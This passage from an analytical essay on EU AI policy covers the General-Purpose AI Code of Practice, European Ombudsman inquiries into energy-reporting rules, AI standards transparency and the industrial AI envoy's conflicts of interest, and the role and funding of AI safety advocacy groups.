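Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all signed the Code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. Google agreed to sign despite similar concerns.

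Meta's refusal to sign shows that the drafters did not give every company what it wanted. It doesn't show that the Code is strict, because Meta may have had its own reasons to stay out. Other companies' signatures are just as ambiguous. A company might sign because the Code requires little of it, or because signing is the easiest way to comply with a law that applies to it anyway.

### The inquiry into energy reporting

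Energy reporting allows a clearer comparison because the AI Act itself sets the standard. Providers must document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they do not know the consumption, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Google told the German finance ministry in February 2025 that detailed disclosure of training infrastructure and its energy use was disproportionate.

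In *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in October that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the Ombudsman. Lagodinsky argued that the Code made a binding duty unenforceable by exempting providers with missing energy data. His complaint is separate from the campaign groups' complaint about the consultants.

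The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it. Anjinho asked the Commission to justify that position and to address the energy rules specifically, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

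The Commission may be right about its formal powers once the Code was finished. But according to Goethe University, Commission departments sent the chairs detailed comments during the drafting. The departments had a chance to raise the energy exemption then.

Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome, and the encouragement is not binding on the Commission. The case supports the view that the Code fell short of the Act on this point, but it does not show that Google's lobbying was the reason. The exemption could have come from a practical worry that developers who rent computing power cannot always get the data.

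### How the drafting records could test influence

The records that a researcher requested from the Commission in December 2025 could provide much better evidence. They include 354 feedback forms on the first draft. There are 229 general forms and 150 from the working group on assessing systemic risk for the second draft, and 158 general forms and 107 from the working group for the third. The Commission also holds 427 submissions to the consultation held before drafting began.

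Everyone who filled in these forms answered questions about the same measures, so a researcher with the full set could record who wanted each measure stricter, looser or removed, and then compare those requests with the next draft. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published its form after the first draft, with questions on how far it agrees with each measure. COMMUNIA (2025) published its response to a similar survey on the second draft.

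If the chairs accepted requests made only by model providers far more often than those made only by rightsholders or only by campaigners, that would be strong evidence of unequal influence. The forms could also show whether anyone besides the large companies wanted discrimination placed on the optional list, and whether criticism of the dataset measure really came from all sides.

In February 2026, the Commission asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents. The researcher objected that this was too few for meaningful analysis, but offered to limit the general forms to comments on safety and security. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total. The public correspondence does not identify the attachments, so it is unclear whether the Commission released any of the forms.

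Even a complete set would leave out what companies told the chairs in person and the internal comments Commission departments made on each draft. A researcher would also need those comments and the workshop minutes to find out why the chairs moved discrimination.

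## What does exposing industry influence achieve, and where does it fit in AI safety advocacy?

Exposing industry influence has made the European Commission explain itself in public, but there is little sign so far that it has changed the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about AI standards is the best case to judge by, because it is finished. It began with a report in January 2025 and ended in November 2026, when the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency.

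### The complaint about AI standards

These standards are for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them in a joint committee. A standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission has approved it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

According to the press release for Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), 54 of the 143 committee members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Only 9%, or about 13 people, came from civil society. Interviewees also described seemingly unconnected experts who backed the same point and later turned out to be working for the same large technology companies.

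The committee does not tell the public whom its members work for. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission about this secrecy before publishing. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of the standards bodies. But it said that data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes, and that the Commission was not responsible for what the bodies produced or how they produced it.

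The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, so that the public could see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring", and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

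The European Commission replied in February 2026, at much greater length than it had replied to the campaigners. It now said it "fully recognises" several key responsibilities in the process, but objected that the complaint had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. About a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found several problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

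The Commission had also ruled out using the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act are based on different ideas of risk. Corporate Europe Observatory had warned that large companies were promoting international standards that often conflict with the Act. The Commission's finding supports that warning, but it also shows that officials can reject an unsuitable standard.

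The Commission disputed that industry dominated the committee. It held no official statistics, but it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That is compatible with the 9% figure, because the Commission's category is much broader, but it conflicts with the 55% for companies and consultancies unless some people the group counted as consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

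Headcounts are also a poor measure of who has influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses chairs the working group on risk management. The EU helps fund such organisations' standards work in all fields. The consumer association ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year. Even so, the Commission acknowledged that these organisations struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

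The Commission's main argument against the proposed rules was that its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest. Doing the same in standards work would keep out the companies that build AI systems and much of the technical knowledge the work requires. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't justify hiding whom the experts work for, since they can disclose an employer and still take part. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on the standards bodies' business model.

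It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and that the court's ruling on public access therefore does not cover drafts and minutes. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In April 2026 she sent a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asking to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness. She pointed out that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

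The decision came on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their standards meaningfully and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho therefore found no maladministration, but she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent and added a series of suggestions. The headline of the European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), reflects the suggestions but omits the finding.

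So the group lost on its central charge, although the Ombudsman shared its concern about secrecy. After almost two years, the public still has no official list of the experts' employers. The group did gain a detailed public account of how the Commission supervises the work. Campaigners can hold the Commission to that account when it decides whether to approve the standards.

### What the Ombudsman can and cannot compel

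The Ombudsman's strongest power is to obtain information. EU institutions must answer her questions and let her inspect documents, including confidential ones that she may not pass on. In the standards case, the Commission obtained documents for her from CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies outside her mandate.

The European Ombudsman cannot impose fines or order an institution to change a decision, publish a document or cancel a contract. If she finds maladministration, she can recommend a remedy, and the institution must reply. If it rejects the recommendation, she can criticise it publicly and report the matter to the European Parliament. She found maladministration in a separate case about urgent law-making. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* (2026) reports that the Commission then agreed that it should record and explain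 exemptions from its normal procedures, and said it would reflect on being more transparent. Even a successful complaint may therefore lead only to better procedures in future.

A court can do more, since it can annul a refusal to release documents. Corporate Europe Observatory requested the experts' affiliations under the EU's access-to-documents law, and the Commission replied that it did not hold them. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider, which is the usual step before going to court. A lawsuit might have failed anyway, because the law covers only documents that an institution holds.

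New legislation could require the standards bodies to publish affiliations, whereas the Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current one on standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal is meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). The Parliament and national governments could add a duty to publish affiliations, and campaigners who ask for one can cite a recent official decision.

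### The Digital Omnibus and the AI envoy

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl applied the method they had used on the Code to the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act. They compared the text with the lobby positions of large technology companies and concluded that it met many of their demands. Trade associations rejected the charge. The comparison has the same weakness as the one between drafts of the Code, because the Commission already wanted simpler rules. The comparison also did not stop the changes to AI law, which received final approval from the member states in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

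The groups' next complaint did not depend on proving influence. The Commission had appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the supervisory board of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. On 10 June 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby asked it to revoke the appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cites Commission rules that require a commissioner to ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory added that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies (Transparency International EU, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

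The Commission had already defended the appointment. Snabe would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Commission did not consider his Siemens role a conflict of interest. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) that the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the adviser was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. That explains why the Commission wanted someone from industry but does not answer the objection that Snabe chairs a company with a large stake in the policy.

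The groups received no reply to their letter. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reported in September that the Ombudsman had opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply to the groups. By November, the European Ombudsman's case, titled *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), was about the conflict of interest itself. It still appears to be open.

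This complaint has a better chance than the one about standards because the rule is clear, the board seats are public, and nobody has to show that Snabe changed a policy. Public pressure has also worked before. In 2024, according to Euronews, a backlash forced Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw her choice for small-business envoy, Markus Pieper, a member of the European Parliament from her own party.

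### Safety groups in the drafting of the Code

Groups concerned with the safety of advanced AI mostly do technical research, advise officials, comment on drafts and organise open letters rather than expose industry influence. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, took part in drafting the Code, as did Pour Demain and The Future Society. All three also criticised the access industry had. Some of this criticism came through the campaigners' report, for which Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was one of the few people to speak on the record.

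Safety groups and rights groups both had an interest in a strong safety chapter. An independent evaluator can test a model for bias as well as for help with biological weapons, and both kinds of group had reason to fear that companies would otherwise evaluate their own models. They also had the same complaint about the closed workshops.

Safety groups, rights groups and authors' organisations differed over which harms the Code should put first. Safety groups care most about rare but catastrophic harms, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes human control. Rights groups wanted providers to assess discrimination and other harms that people already experience. Authors' organisations mainly wanted to know which works companies had trained on, and a better test for dangerous capabilities would not have helped them.

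The final Code favoured the safety groups, whose main concerns are on its list of compulsory risks. Rights groups and authors lost ground on discrimination and datasets. Skilled advocacy may be part of the reason, but the safety groups' demands were also closer to what leading companies already did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. A duty to assess such risks was easier for them to accept than a duty to investigate where their training data came from.

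Safety groups have a reason to support investigations of lobbying even when the code's safety chapter turns out well, because a process that lets companies remove the duties they dislike most could let them remove safety duties next time.

### Staying in or walking out

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, quit the drafting because it thought the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Most other civil society organisations stayed.

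The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can credibly threaten to leave. In the drafting of the Code, that threat worked much better for companies than for campaigners, because the Commission wanted companies' signatures, whereas one civil society organisation among hundreds could leave without delaying the process.

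By leaving, Reporters Without Borders avoided lending its name to a text it opposed and showed the public that the consultation had not satisfied every participant. But an organisation that leaves gives up its chance to comment on later drafts. The last round brought fundamental rights back into the assessment of other risks, which suggests that staying was worthwhile for some groups.

Those who stayed also made the investigation possible, since the campaigners could describe the muted microphones and the Slido votes only because participants told them. If every critical organisation had left after the first draft, there would have been fewer witnesses to what followed. It is sensible for some groups to negotiate and pass on what they may lawfully share to others who investigate. Officials may trust the negotiators less as a result, which probably explains why several sources asked for anonymity.

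### Does exposure work?

Exposure might deter companies and officials from private dealings that they would have to defend later. The best evidence is the Commission's later code on labelling AI-generated content, for which it published the kind of records that critics of the first Code had asked for. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, but nobody has shown that it did. However, the Commission appointed the envoy after two years of complaints about industry's influence on AI policy, which is evidence against a deterrent effect.

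The case for exposure is stronger when the goal is to keep a public record and provide grounds for complaints. Without the 2025 report on standards, there would probably have been no inquiry, and the Commission might never have explained how it supervises the committee.

Research on regulatory capture suggests that exposure addresses only some kinds of industry influence. In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy which policy outcomes would amount to capture and how companies might bring them about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how much influence each channel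 has. The study also covers only the United States, where lobbying rules differ from the EU's.

Meeting records and leaked papers are good at revealing advocacy but much less useful against agenda-setting. If officials come to believe that Europe's main problem is too much regulation, companies no longer need to ask them to delete a particular provision, and there may be no incriminating document to find. Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency, but also independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society.

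Published workshop minutes help outsiders challenge a company only if they know enough to spot a mistake. Safety groups can help because many employ people who understand how developers test models. If an investigator shows that Google objected to a measure, a technical specialist can say whether the objection was sound.

### Are safety groups themselves too influential?

Critics also accuse safety advocates of undue influence. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leading AI companies, was funding AI advisers in US congressional offices. Critics feared that these advisers would shift lawmakers' attention from harms such as bias to speculative catastrophes, and would promote licensing rules that would protect the largest companies from competition.

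This argument has a reasonable basis. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that a rule is often supported both by people who believe in it and by people who profit from it. In the United States, Baptists favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers favoured them because they removed legal competitors. A sincere safety advocate can likewise help a large AI laboratory. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study also worried about regulation that overemphasises some policy goals at the expense of others.

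Most of the cost of the Code's safety chapter falls on large AI companies, so the charge that safety groups serve those companies is weak in the case of the Code. Google and Meta would hardly have lobbied for lighter drafts if they expected the rules to protect them from rivals. A smaller developer of frontier models, such as Mistral, might still find the duties harder to afford.

The charge that safety views were over-represented has more merit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI, chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Authors had no comparable representative among the people writing the text. Bengio knows the subject well, but experts also bring views about which risks deserve attention.

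Safety groups should therefore accept the same scrutiny they want for companies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received early funding from Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI, and a much larger donation from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. These donations don't show that the institute's advice is wrong, but officials and other participants should know about them, just as they should know which companies pay the consultants on a standards committee.
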